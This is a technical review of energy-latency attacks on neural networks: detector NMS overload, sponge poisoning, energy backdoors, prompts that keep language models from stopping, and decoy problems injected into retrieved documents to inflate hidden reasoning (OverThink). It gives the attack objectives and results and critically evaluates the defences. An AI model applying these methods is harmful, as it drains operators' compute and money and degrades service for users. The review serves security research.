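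On a powerful GPU, processing time grows much more slowly than the number of comparisons. Gu and colleagues describe an attack called Groundswell that raised the number of candidates from 101 to about 19,000. This required up to 35,000 times as many comparisons, but the total time rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, a factor of 2.7. The detector also found only 18 per cent of the objects it had originally detected, so the attack would have been obvious. A gentler version preserved 64 per cent of the original detections but took 24 milliseconds, within the study's 30-millisecond limit for automated driving.

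### Whether the detector attacks work in practice

In *Latency NMS Attacks* (2025), Monteuuis and colleagues used a test framework named EVADE to re-test Phantom Sponges, Beyond PhantomSponges, Overload and an older attack called Daedalus across 7 hardware platforms, 15 YOLO models and 3 datasets. They conclude that the attacks do not produce the claimed delays, and that tasks relying on the detector can tolerate the delays that do occur.

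The attacks also transferred poorly between models and types of picture. According to Gu and colleagues, who examined the study in detail, a picture built to slow one YOLO model did not slow other versions or sizes. The reusable patterns of Phantom Sponges and its successor failed when the type of picture changed, even from one set of driving scenes to another. An attacker would therefore need to know exactly which model the target uses and what kind of pictures its camera takes. The attacks still worked after the model was converted to other file formats, and Overload also worked on a model that used less precise numbers to save computation.

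The re-evaluation makes a strong case on transfer but a weaker one on delay. It found little practical effect when duplicates are removed on a GPU, which can compare many boxes at once. Gu and colleagues caution that the conclusion about hardware rests on analysis rather than on timing every attack on every platform. Three defences removed the attacks' effect on the number of boxes left at the end, but the work of duplicate removal depends on how many boxes enter that step. *Overload* reports that the strength of its attack depends on the hardware, so the attack could cause a large slowdown on a small device and a minor one elsewhere.

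EVADE also did not test attacks on other parts of a vehicle's vision system. *CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) attacked vehicles that combine sensor data they receive from each other. Sending manipulated data increased total processing time more than 90-fold, to over 3 seconds per frame, on a real vehicle test system. Monteuuis also co-authored that study. DetStorm, which Gu and colleagues also discuss, caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds by projecting images into the scene.

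Newer detectors avoid the problem by producing only one box per object, so there are no duplicates to remove. *TrackFlood* (2026) therefore targets the tracker, the software that follows objects from one video frame to the next. A tracker must match each new detection with the objects it already follows, so phantom objects add to its work too. All these results for detectors and trackers measure delay, and they do not show how much extra energy a device would use.

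### Removing the savings during training

An attacker who can tamper with a model's training does not need to alter any inputs afterwards. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues trained image classifiers to produce few zeros on every picture. A company that pays someone else to train its model could receive such a classifier. The attack is also possible in federated learning, where many participants contribute updates to a shared model.

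Training normally adjusts a model's parameters w to minimise its prediction error L. The attacker adds a term that rewards activity:

minimise Σ_D L(x, y, w) − λ Σ_P E(x, w)

D is the whole training set and P is the part the attacker controls. For each picture x with correct label y, E estimates how many activations are not zero, and λ sets how much weight this has relative to accuracy. An exact count would jump abruptly from 0 to 1, which the usual training methods cannot handle, so the team used a smooth substitute. Each activation φ contributes

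φ² / (φ² + σ)

where σ is a small positive constant. The result is 0 if the activation is zero and close to 1 if φ² is much larger than σ. A small activation therefore counts almost as much as a large one, and the model can satisfy the attacker without producing extreme values that would harm its accuracy.

The team measured energy on the same simulated zero-skipping chip that Shumailov and colleagues used for sponge examples. The table shows the results when the attacker controlled 15 per cent of the training updates. The limit is 1/r, where r is the clean model's energy use with zero-skipping divided by its energy use without it. CIFAR10 contains small pictures of everyday objects, GTSRB contains traffic signs and CelebA contains faces.

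| Network and pictures | r | Limit | Energy factor reached | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, poisoned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR10 | 0.749 | 1.34 | 1.23 | 92.3 | 90.9 |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | 0.689 | 1.45 | 1.30 | 88.0 | 87.9 |
| ResNet18, GTSRB | 0.767 | 1.30 | 1.26 | 94.7 | 92.9 |
| VGG16, GTSRB | 0.708 | 1.41 | 1.35 | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| ResNet18, CelebA | 0.673 | 1.49 | 1.46 | 76.2 | 78.1 |
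| VGG16, CelebA | 0.627 | 1.59 | 1.57 | 77.1 | 79.7 |

Poisoning removed most of the chip's savings in every case, and nearly all of them on CelebA. Controlling more of the training made little difference, since the highest factor was still 1.56 when the attacker controlled only 5 per cent of the updates. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on the first two sets of pictures and rose on CelebA, so a buyer who checked only accuracy would probably accept the model.

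A limit on energy use might not expose the attack either. The attacker can lower λ until the model meets the limit, and a buyer has no obvious baseline for the model's energy use, because the clean models ranged from 63 to 77 per cent of full energy use. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* reports that further training with the opposite objective can restore the zeros, but describes the cost as prohibitive for most users.

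### Altering a finished model and hiding the effect

SkipSponge, the attack by te Lintelo and colleagues, needs no retraining. It raises some of a trained network's biases, the constants added to its values before ReLU, so that more values stay above zero. The attacker raises them step by step, checking on a small set of samples that the model still performs well. In the team's tests, energy use rose by 1.4 to 13.1 per cent, depending on the model. That is well below the best results of sponge poisoning, but the attacker needs only the model file and a few samples, not control over training.

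Both attacks raise energy use on every input, so an operator could notice them by comparing the model with a clean copy. A backdoor avoids this by linking the effect to a trigger, such as a small pattern in the picture. During training, the attacker rewards high activity on pictures that contain the trigger and normal behaviour on all others. A test with ordinary pictures then shows normal accuracy and energy use. The attacker must later give the model an input containing the trigger, but can choose when the extra energy use occurs.

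Gu and colleagues list an energy backdoor that reduces activation sparsity and another that overloads the step where an object detector removes duplicate boxes. *Event Burst Trigger* (2026) applies the second attack to spiking object detectors. These detectors' candidate boxes depend on activity that builds up over time, so a sudden burst of pulses might overload duplicate removal more easily than phantom objects in an ordinary image do. Poisoned training can also teach a language model not to end its answers.

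An attacker can also change a model while it is in memory. Rowhammer flips stored bits by accessing neighbouring memory cells very rapidly. Gu and colleagues cite an attack that used it to change an object detector's parameters. Flipping 31 bits increased latency by up to 71.6 milliseconds, a reported factor of 20.4. A related attack on spiking networks, called EOS, lowers the threshold at which units send a pulse, so they send pulses more often on every input.

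### Which chips skip zeros

Attacks on activation sparsity mainly threaten specialised hardware, because ordinary GPU software generally does not skip zeros. One of the earliest specialised designs, a research project called Cnvlutin, was based on the observation that on average 44 per cent of a network's operations involve a zero. According to *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, skipping these operations halved energy use and raised throughput by a factor of 1.37. Later designs include Eyeriss and Nvidia's SCNN.

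Samsung's Exynos 9820 phone chip is a commercial example. Its AI processor performs 11.5 trillion operations per second per watt when 75 per cent of a network's weights are zero, compared with 3.6 trillion when none are, according to *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023). These figures are for weights, which stay the same for every input. They don't measure how much energy the chip saves by skipping zero activations.

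The same team tested sponge poisoning on two Qualcomm phone chips but did not establish that either chip skips zero activations. They ran MobileNetV3, a small image classifier, for more than half an hour and measured the battery drain. On the newer Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, the clean model used 16 per cent of the battery and the most strongly poisoned model used 21 per cent. On the older Snapdragon 845, the clean model used 16 per cent and the most strongly poisoned model used 18 per cent, and the team drew no firm conclusion from those figures.

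The electrical readings reported by Wang and colleagues give little support to their claim, based on the newer chip, that modern accelerators are more vulnerable. On that chip, average power rose by 12 per cent after poisoning, from 6.3 to 7.1 watts, but running time fell by 9 per cent. Multiplying power by time gives about 14.1 kilojoules for the clean model and 14.4 for the poisoned one, an increase of only 2 per cent. Including the first ten rounds of the test, which these readings leave out, barely changes the result. For a second classifier, MobileNetV2, the battery fell by 20 per cent with the poisoned model and 16 per cent with the clean one, yet the same calculation gives slightly lower energy use for the poisoned model. Phones report battery level only in whole percentage points, and both chips slowed down when they became hot, so the test does not establish that sponge poisoning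 drains a real phone faster.

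## Attacks that keep a language model from ending its answer

A language model also saves energy by stopping as soon as its answer is complete. An attacker can prevent this by keeping the model from producing its end-of-sequence token, so that the answer runs on towards the length limit. These attacks don't require a special chip, so they threaten far more systems than attacks on activation sparsity do.

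### What a longer answer costs

Suppose a model reads a prompt of n tokens and writes an answer of m tokens. The energy it uses has three parts:

E(n, m) = R(n) + b × m + c × [n × m + m(m − 1)/2]

R(n) is the energy for reading the prompt. The constant b is the energy each writing step takes regardless of the text's length, mostly for loading the model's parameters. The last term is the energy for reading the KV cache, which the model also does at every step. When the model writes token i, the cache holds n + i − 1 tokens, and c is the energy for reading one of them. Adding up n + i − 1 over all m steps gives the expression in brackets.

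In a short exchange, writing the answer uses most of the energy. At the rates Ruf and Detyniecki measured for one request at a time, a 50-token prompt takes about half a joule to read, and a 200-token answer takes about 1,400 joules to write. If the answer ran to 4,096 tokens, writing it would take about 28,000 joules, or nearly 8 watt-hours. The energy used to process the context matters more for long texts and on busy servers, where a batch of requests shares the energy for loading the parameters but each request has its own KV cache.

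### How the output limit bounds the factor

Most operators limit the number of tokens in an answer. If ordinary answers average m₀ tokens and the limit is L, no attack can multiply the average output by more than L/m₀. With a limit of 4,096 tokens and ordinary answers of 200, the factor cannot exceed about 20. Halving the limit would halve that maximum, so the limit also serves as a defence. A published factor therefore depends partly on the token limit and the length of ordinary answers in the test.

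The bound applies strictly to tokens. Energy use can rise by a larger factor, because later tokens take more energy than earlier ones, or by a smaller one, because some of the energy, such as that used to read the prompt, does not grow with the length of the answer.

To get close to the limit, an attack has to keep working for thousands of steps. Suppose the model has the same probability q of ending its answer at each step. The average length is then

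(1 − (1 − q)^L) / q

If a model has a probability q of 1 in 200 of producing the end-of-sequence token at each step, its answers average about 200 tokens. For answers to average 90 per cent of a 4,096-token limit, q has to fall to about 1 in 19,000. In real models q varies from step to step, but the calculation shows how much an attack has to suppress the end-of-sequence token.

### From small edits to Engorgio

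NMTSloth (Chen and colleagues, 2022) lengthened the output of translation models through small edits to the source sentence. LLMEffiChecker (2024) takes the same approach, editing characters, words or sentence structure. It looks for the tokens most closely linked to long outputs and changes as little as possible, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *LoopLLM*.

According to Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble On*, such edits have much less effect on current language models, which split unfamiliar words into known fragments and so tolerate typing errors. Their own attack, Engorgio, builds a whole prompt from scratch. It chooses the prompt to minimise

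Σ p_i(end) + λ × mismatch

where p_i(end) is the probability that the model gives to the end-of-sequence token at position i. The sum covers every position because the attacker cannot predict where the model would otherwise stop.

The mismatch term, weighted by λ, measures how badly the model predicts the text being optimised. Engorgio optimises a prompt together with a long continuation, but the attacker sends only the prompt. The model must then write a similar continuation itself, which is more likely if it predicts the whole text well.

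Tokens cannot change gradually, so Engorgio starts with a weighted mixture of all possible tokens at each position. It calculates how each weight affects the objective and adjusts the weights accordingly. The mixtures eventually settle on particular tokens, and the attacker uses the first few dozen as the prompt.

Dong and colleagues tested 13 open models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Engorgio prompts made outputs roughly 2 to 13 times as long as ordinary ones, typically reaching over 90 per cent of the output length limit. The attacker needs the model's parameters to build the prompt, but only an ordinary user's access to send it. The team also tried prompts built with one model on other models, which requires no access to the target's parameters.

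### Repetition instead of suppression

Li and colleagues argue that a prompt has less influence on the end-of-sequence token as the answer grows, so their attack, LoopLLM, makes the model repeat itself. A language model chooses each token based on the text so far, so every repetition makes another more likely. After a few rounds, almost all the probability falls on the repeated tokens, leaving very little for the end-of-sequence token.

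Repeated text in the prompt is not enough to start a loop in a chat model, because the chat format separates the user's text from the model's. In the team's tests, more repetition in the prompt did not make the output more predictable, but a few repetitions in the output did. LoopLLM therefore attaches a 30-token suffix to an ordinary question and tunes it until the model copies the pattern into its answer. The suffix starts as a segment of one or five tokens, repeated to fill the available length. The attack then changes individual tokens to minimise

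−(1/N) × Σ log(P_i)

where N is the length of the output and P_i is the total probability of the segment's tokens at output position i. At each step, the attack calculates which replacements look most promising, tests 128 of them and keeps the best. It stops after at most 20 steps.

The team tested the attack on 12 open chat models with 100 ordinary questions. The table shows five of the models, all attacked with the one-token segment. The last column gives the highest factor the limit allowed.

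| Model | Limit (tokens) | Ordinary answer | Attacked answer | Factor | Limit ÷ ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 8,192 | 298 | 7,439 | 25.0 | 27.5 |
| GLM4-9B | 4,096 | 188 | 3,730 | 19.8 | 21.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 4,096 | 353 | 3,892 | 11.0 | 11.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 2,048 | 309 | 1,930 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| Llama3-1B | 1,024 | 294 | 1,024 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The attack reached between 91 and 100 per cent of the limit on all five models, but the factors range from 3.5 to 25, mostly because the limits differed. The researchers set the limits with their own computing resources in mind. Some models resisted better, such as StableLM-3B, which averaged 712 tokens under a limit of 1,024.

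The same tests cast doubt on how well Engorgio works against chat models. On Llama2-7B it raised the average output only from 309 to 507 tokens, while LLMEffiChecker, which Dong and colleagues had considered largely obsolete, reached 782. Engorgio may have done worse here partly because Li and colleagues used it to tune a suffix for an ordinary question, whereas Dong and colleagues sent their crafted text on its own. In plain text completion with a limit of 1,024 tokens, Engorgio did better, averaging 866 on the same model. But ordinary inputs already averaged 475 tokens in that setting, so the limit allowed an attack to little more than double the output.

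LoopLLM also needs access to a model's parameters. To attack a model they cannot inspect, Li and colleagues tune the suffix on several open models at once and choose changes that work well on all of them. These models must split text into the same tokens so that the calculations can be combined. They report that this improved transfer to two commercial models, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, by around 40 per cent. They mainly measured output length and did not base these comparisons on energy readings.

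### Searching with queries alone

*Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests attackers who can only send prompts and count the tokens that come back. The attackers know how the target model splits text into tokens but nothing else about its workings.

One of the two attacks, EOGen, is a genetic search like the one Shumailov and colleagues used. Its prompts are three to seven tokens long, all English words. The search scores each prompt by the number of tokens the model writes, minus twice the length of the prompt. If the model ends its answer, the search also subtracts five points for every token left before the limit. A full run takes about 10,000 queries.

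The researchers measured output in context windows, the amount of text a model can nominally handle at once, and let the models write up to four windows. On Phi-3-mini, EOGen's prompts produced 1.39 windows on average, compared with 0.27 for ordinary instructions, 0.51 for short strings of random words and 0.96 for prompts that simply asked for endless text.

The paper says that EOGen outperformed all the simpler prompts on every model, but on DeepSeek-Coder, random words did slightly better, averaging 0.50 windows against EOGen's 0.49. On Llama-2-7B, EOGen averaged 0.47 windows and random words 0.42.

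The other attack, RL-GOAL, trains a small neural network to write prefixes of up to 64 tokens, rewarding it when the target writes a long answer. The team trained it against Llama-2-7B and tested it on four models, with 1,000 runs each. Each factor in the table is the average with the prefix divided by the average without it.

| Model | Tokens, no prefix | Tokens, with prefix | Token factor | Time factor | Context windows written | Runs that hit the limit (%) |
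|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1,477 | 8,342 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 2.04 | 28.7 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 369 | 2,055 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 2,687 | 11,061 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 2.70 | 46.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,671 | 3,113 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.52 | 0.3 |

The attack multiplied Llama-2-13B-chat's output by 5.6, as much as for the smaller Llama model. Manu and colleagues call the 13B model comparatively robust because none of its answers reached four context windows or ran to the limit. Dividing an answer's length by the context window shows how far it overran the model's capacity, but an operator who wants to know the extra cost needs to compare that length with an ordinary answer's.

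Some of the effect came from simply adding a prefix. When the team replaced the trained attacker with one that chose tokens at random, Llama-2-7B's answers averaged 3,708 tokens, 2.5 times as many as without a prefix. Training the attacker multiplied that average by another 2.2 and raised the share of answers longer than two context windows from 3.4 to 36 per cent.

The team measured time but not energy use. All the models were small. A server that ended every answer at the context window would have prevented the longest outputs. Training the attacker also takes many long queries, which a commercial provider could notice or limit.

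Plain requests can also produce very long answers. *BenchOverflow* is a benchmark of nine types of ordinary prompts that have this effect, tested on nine open and commercial models with a limit of 5,000 tokens. In the LoopLLM tests, a short request for an endless answer made the output 1.3 to 1.8 times as long.

### Chatter Attack

Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Chatter Attack*, target reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, sometimes hidden from the user, before answering. They argue that steering thousands of tokens is unreliable because one unexpected token can send the text in another direction, so their attack steers only the first few words of the model's output. It places a 20-token prefix before the user's question, tuned so that the model opens with a short phrase doubting the question or the approach to it. Reasoning models often write such phrases even without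 the attack, and then continue with further checks and alternatives.

The attack minimises a weighted sum of three terms. The first makes the opening phrase more likely. The second increases that phrase's influence on the tokens that follow words such as "wait" and "however". The third spreads probability over more tokens, because a model's predictions normally become more certain as it approaches the final answer. The first term produces most of the added length. With that term alone, one model's answers averaged 8,088 tokens, compared with 424 for ordinary answers and 13,346 for the full attack.

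Miao and colleagues tested three open reasoning models with a limit of 16,384 tokens. The table gives their results on school-level word problems (GSM8K), harder high-school mathematics (MATH-500) and multiple-choice problems (MathQA). R1-7B is a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Problems | Ordinary tokens | Attacked tokens | Token factor | Time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | GSM8K | 424 | 13,346 | 31.5 | 22.4 |
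| R1-7B | MATH-500 | 1,271 | 9,578 | 7.5 | 5.7 |
| R1-7B | MathQA | 411 | 7,429 | 18.1 | 14.3 |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 991 | 3,298 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 3,007 | 5,303 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| QwQ-32B | MathQA | 3,956 | 6,915 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | GSM8K | 253 | 1,980 | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 | 390 | 1,893 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | MathQA | 113 | 911 | 8.1 | 8.5 |

The paper's summary gives the factor of 31.5, but the median of the nine factors is 7.5. R1-7B's answers to the GSM8K problems used 81 per cent of the limit on average, so a lower limit would have reduced that factor considerably. The answers from gpt-oss-20b used at most 12 per cent of the limit, so its factors reflect the attack more than the configuration.

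The team compared the attack with more than ten alternatives. With R1-7B on GSM8K problems, the best alternative produced 1,457 tokens and Engorgio produced 569. The attack's advantage was much smaller on QwQ-32B. It produced 3,298 tokens there, but a plain instruction to reason in exhaustive detail produced 2,634, so an attacker with no technical knowledge could have got most of the effect.

Chatter Attack also often keeps the model from answering correctly, which a user who needed the answer would probably notice. R1-7B's accuracy fell from 99.4 to 70.4 per cent on GSM8K and from 92.5 to 16.4 per cent on MATH-500, mainly because many outputs reached the length limit before the model gave a result.

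The version described so far needs access to the model's parameters. A black-box version uses the results of earlier attempts to estimate which prefix to try next. It reached a factor of 18.5 on R1-7B's GSM8K problems, but it still appears to need the probabilities that the model gives to certain tokens, which a service may not reveal.

On commercial services, the results depended heavily on how the attackers built the prefix. Prefixes tuned on the small open models lengthened the output of OpenAI's o3 by a factor of 1.9 to 2.7. They lengthened DeepSeek-R1's answers by only 24 per cent on GSM8K, and the margins of error for ordinary and attacked answers overlap. The black-box version did better against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger and newer model. It raised output 11.9-fold on GSM8K, from 240 to 2,860 tokens, and 2.6- to 3.2-fold on three harder sets of tasks. Ordinary answers to those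 tasks were already roughly 1,900 to 6,000 tokens long, which leaves less room for a large proportional increase.

The team also simulated a service running R1-7B on one data-centre GPU, with attack prompts making up a tenth of the traffic. The average number of requests in progress rose from 2.2 to 17.4, and the writing speed fell from 79 to 60 tokens per second. The wait for the first token rose from 22 to 40 milliseconds, which a person would hardly notice. Larger shares of attack traffic caused serious congestion.

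None of these tests measured energy use, so the increase in joules is unknown. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the attack works less well on chat models that do not write out their reasoning.

### Pictures that lengthen the answer

If a model accepts pictures, an attacker can also use one to lengthen its answer. Gao, Bai and colleagues craft such pictures in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images* (2024). Miao and colleagues group this attack with Engorgio because both make the end-of-sequence token less likely. Crafting the picture requires access to the model's parameters, but anyone who can upload it, or place it where someone else will submit it, can then use it.

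### Poisoned training and flipped bits

An attacker can also keep a model from ending its answers by changing the model itself.

A model learns when to stop from the end-of-sequence tokens in its training examples. If an attacker adds examples with long answers that lack this token, the model can learn to keep generating text. Denial-of-service poisoning, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024, exploits this during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a trained model to a particular use. Manu and colleagues point out that the attacker must control the fine-tuning data. The attacker could be someone who supplies a dataset or someone who fine-tunes a model and offers it to others.

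BitHydra (2025) flips selected bits in a model's stored weights to make the end-of-sequence token less likely. The attacker needs to know the weights to choose which bits to flip. Flipping them requires a way to tamper with the memory of the machine that runs the model, such as Rowhammer, which is much harder to obtain than an ordinary user account. The cost formula and the output limit also apply to poisoned and tampered models.

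Tampering with a model can affect far more requests than crafted prompts do. Suppose ordinary answers average 200 tokens and the limit is 4,096. If one request in a hundred contains a crafted prompt that runs to the limit, total output rises by about 20 per cent. If a tampered model runs to the limit on every request, output rises by a factor of 20, although an operator would notice the fault sooner unless the attacker had tied it to a trigger.

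## Attacks that make reasoning models think longer

Reasoning tokens make up the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes before its answer. They count towards m in the formula for the energy of a longer answer, and providers charge for them as output. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not show these tokens to users, partly because competitors could train their own models on them. Two identical answers can therefore differ greatly in cost without the user noticing.

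### Why a short question can take thousands of tokens

Models reason longer when a problem seems to need more steps, and a problem with many steps can be stated in very few words. Kumar and colleagues gave several kinds of problem to OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini and to DeepSeek-R1. Sudoku puzzles took 21,080 reasoning tokens on average, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which most people would find far harder, took 8,923.

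The team suggests that Sudokus prolong reasoning because reasoning models check their steps and go back when they find an error. A Sudoku consists of many small steps that are easy to check, so the model can keep testing and retrying. By this explanation, a model is less likely to go back and explore alternatives when a problem is too hard for it to verify its steps.

Reasoning models also waste tokens when nobody is attacking them. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that models like o1 reason at disproportionate length. Fan and colleagues found in 2025 that when a question lacks necessary information, models tend to repeat the same reasoning instead of pointing out the gap. *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes both findings and reports how missing information affected four models. DeepSeek-R1's answers to simple word problems averaged 202 tokens when the problems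 were complete and 2,319 when information was missing, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers shortened from 455 to 380 tokens.

A user who forgets to mention a number could accidentally make an answer eleven times as long, so a long answer is weak evidence of an attack.

### A decoy problem in a retrieved document

OverThink targets applications that read outside text, such as a chatbot that looks up web pages before answering. The attacker alters a page or document that the application is likely to retrieve, so they don't need to send it anything.

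The attacker first chooses a decoy, a harmless problem with many small, checkable steps. Kumar and colleagues mostly used Markov decision processes, in which the solver calculates the expected reward of a series of choices. A language model then writes variations on the best decoys found so far. The attacker scores each variation by the average logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens it causes in the target or a substitute model. Averaging is necessary because the same text causes a different amount of reasoning each time, and the logarithm reduces the influence of unusually long runs.

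Next, the attacker adds wording that gives the model a plausible reason to solve the decoy without mentioning it in the answer. The attacker then inserts the decoy and this wording into the page, either as a generic block that fits any document or as a passage tied to the page's subject.

When a user asks a question, the application sends the model the question and the altered page. The model works through the decoy in its hidden reasoning, then answers the user from the rest of the page. The user sees a normal answer, and the application's owner pays for the extra tokens.

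The team tested the generic version on nine models. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens for six of them on factual questions from FreshQA, which come with long Wikipedia pages, and from SQuAD, which come with short passages.

| Model | FreshQA, ordinary | FreshQA, attacked | Factor | SQuAD, ordinary | SQuAD, attacked | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 | 7,150 | 13 | 160 | 7,440 | 46 |
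| o3-mini | 560 | 2,180 | 4 | 140 | 4,900 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 560 | 3,610 | 6 | 150 | 2,940 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 | 5,820 | 13 | 160 | 6,120 | 39 |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 | 1,710 | 5 | 140 | 2,870 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 | 3,190 | 6 | 220 | 4,450 | 20 |

The factor of 46 for o1 is the highest in the study, mainly because o1 normally uses few reasoning tokens on SQuAD questions. Under attack, it used about as many on SQuAD as on FreshQA, which normally takes far more. The team also tested three kinds of story problem, called MuSR, that require multi-step reasoning. Across all five tasks, the attack added about 6,400 to 7,300 tokens to o1's reasoning. The decoy thus adds a roughly fixed amount of work for this model, so the factor is highest for questions that would otherwise need little reasoning.

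The inserted text added only about 330 tokens to the input for most models. Kumar and colleagues did not measure energy use. Ruf and Detyniecki measured nearly 7 joules per output token on a small model. At that rate, 7,000 extra tokens would use about 13 watt-hours, but the figure for o1 could be very different.

Accuracy changed little in most cases. GPT-5's accuracy on FreshQA fell from 84 to 80 per cent, and o1's rose from 91 to 95. Some drops were larger, such as Claude 3.7's fall from 80 to 66 per cent on murder mysteries.

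These results understate what a more determined attacker could achieve, because the team considered it too expensive to optimise the decoys for all nine models. In a smaller test of 50 FreshQA questions on GPT-5, optimising the generic decoy raised the average from 3,600 to 11,900 reasoning tokens. An optimised decoy written to fit the page's subject raised it to 15,500, or 27.7 times the normal number. Decoys can also work on models they were not built for. Text optimised on o1 multiplied DeepSeek-R1's reasoning by 12, although text optimised on o1-mini multiplied o1's by only 2.9.

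*CODE* (2026) describes a related attack that also plants text in a document collection but uses contradictions to prolong the model's deliberation.

### Countermeasures tested against OverThink

Kumar and colleagues tested several defences on the MuSR story problems, where the generic attack had raised average reasoning length from 540 to 3,710 tokens. Three commercial or open detectors of malicious prompts, Lakera, GA Guard and Llama Guard, flagged none of the altered documents. A decoy contains no request for harmful content, so such detectors have little to recognise.

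The team then had another model process each document before the reasoning model read it. In one version, this other model removed text that seemed irrelevant to the user's question, and in the other it paraphrased the whole document.

| Defence | Decoy | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary document, no defence | None | 540 | 60 |
| Removing irrelevant text | Generic | 3,030 | 0 |
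| Removing irrelevant text | Woven in | 450 | 30 |
| Paraphrasing | Generic | 250 | 50 |
| Paraphrasing | Woven in | 820 | 40 |

Removing text stopped the woven-in decoy but also removed useful information, and it failed completely against the generic decoy. Paraphrasing worked much better. With it, the model reasoned less than usual for one decoy and about 1.5 times as much as usual for the other.

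The team describes the tested defences as "largely ineffective", but that seems too harsh a judgement of paraphrasing. Its drawbacks are that it lowers accuracy and requires running another model on every document. The accuracy figures are also uncertain. They are all multiples of ten, which suggests a small sample, and the text gives one result as 40 per cent while the table gives it as 30 per cent.

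Some providers offer a setting for reasoning effort. Lowering it reduced the number of tokens produced under attack, but not the factor by which the attack increased token use. On o1, the attack produced 10,180 tokens at high effort and 4,940 at low effort, which is 14 times the ordinary number at low effort.

### How attackers search for demanding prompts

An attacker can also send a demanding question directly. To find one by trial and error, they have to wait for each answer, and the wait grows as the questions become more demanding. In one test in *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model took 23 seconds to answer the weakest of seven attack prompts and 191 seconds to answer the strongest.

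ReasoningBomb avoids this wait by predicting the length of an answer. After an open model reads a puzzle, a small neural network takes about 0.2 milliseconds to estimate from the model's internal state how much it would write. The team used these estimates to train another language model, with 8 billion parameters, to write puzzles that lead to long reasoning. The training rewards variety and gives no reward for puzzles that exceed a limit of 128, 256 or 512 tokens. Without the reward for variety, the puzzle-writing model tended to repeat the same puzzle.

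On puzzles the predictor had not seen, its estimates correlated at 0.56 with the actual answer lengths and correctly identified the longer of two answers about 71 per cent of the time. Training requires access to an open model's internal values, but the attacker can then send the finished puzzles to a commercial service as an ordinary user.

The puzzles are also hard to distinguish from normal questions. A filter that combined a test for unnatural text with a judgement by GPT-4o flagged 0.2 per cent of them, but every Engorgio prompt.

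Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *ThinkTrap*, which runs the target model but tries to use few queries. Instead of changing words directly, the attack adjusts a short list of numbers z and converts it into a prompt:

E = A × z

The attack searches for a short list of numbers, z, that produces a prompt with a long answer. A fixed table of random numbers, A, converts z into E, which contains a numerical description of every token in the prompt. The attack replaces each description with the closest real token from an open model's vocabulary, sends the prompt to the target and counts the output tokens. It then shifts the search towards values of z that gave longer answers. For a 20-token prompt, z contained 20 numbers. If a model describes each token with 4,096 numbers, the attacker would otherwise have to adjust about 82,000. The method needs no access to the target's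 parameters or probabilities.

The attack by Wang and colleagues also needs only queries, but it works on the logic of a question. It splits mathematical problems into premises and a final question, then exchanges, adds or removes these parts until they no longer fit together. This is a genetic algorithm like the one behind the original sponge examples, and the researchers call it hierarchical because it can exchange either whole questions or single premises. Each altered problem receives the score

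f = α × length + (1 − α) × hesitation

The attack combines length, the number of reasoning tokens, with hesitation, the number of words that signal doubt or self-correction. It puts both on a common scale, and α sets their relative weight. On competition mathematics, an α of 0.7 gave answers averaging 18,315 tokens, compared with 6,258 when the search used only length. Each search takes about 60 queries.

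*ExtendAttack* (2025) works without such a search by replacing characters in a question with numerical codes. The model has to decode these before it can work out what the user is asking. The attacker needs no access to the model's internals.

### Results compared with ordinary questions

Liu and colleagues tested ReasoningBomb on seven open models, including two without a separate reasoning phase, and three commercial reasoning models. The table shows the average number of tokens the models wrote, including the answer, in response to puzzles of up to 256 tokens and to several kinds of ordinary or simpler prompts.

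| Prompts | All ten models | Claude 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 1,158 | 401 | 1,232 | 781 |
| Everyday reasoning questions (SimpleBench) | 4,267 | 4,253 | 1,505 | 2,411 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 11,926 | 9,591 | 2,222 | 11,534 |
| Puzzles from ReasoningBomb's puzzle writer before training | 12,201 | 19,328 | 4,785 | 15,580 |
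| ReasoningBomb | 18,759 | 24,701 | 6,783 | 21,646 |

The team reports that the attack makes models write 6 to 7 times as many tokens as benign queries do. That figure matches a comparison with the average for SimpleQA and SimpleBench. The attack's puzzles produced 16 times as many tokens as SimpleQA's factual questions and 4.4 times as many as SimpleBench's everyday reasoning questions, but only 1.6 times as many as competition mathematics, the closest match in difficulty. A user could therefore cause much of the effect by submitting genuine competition mathematics problems.

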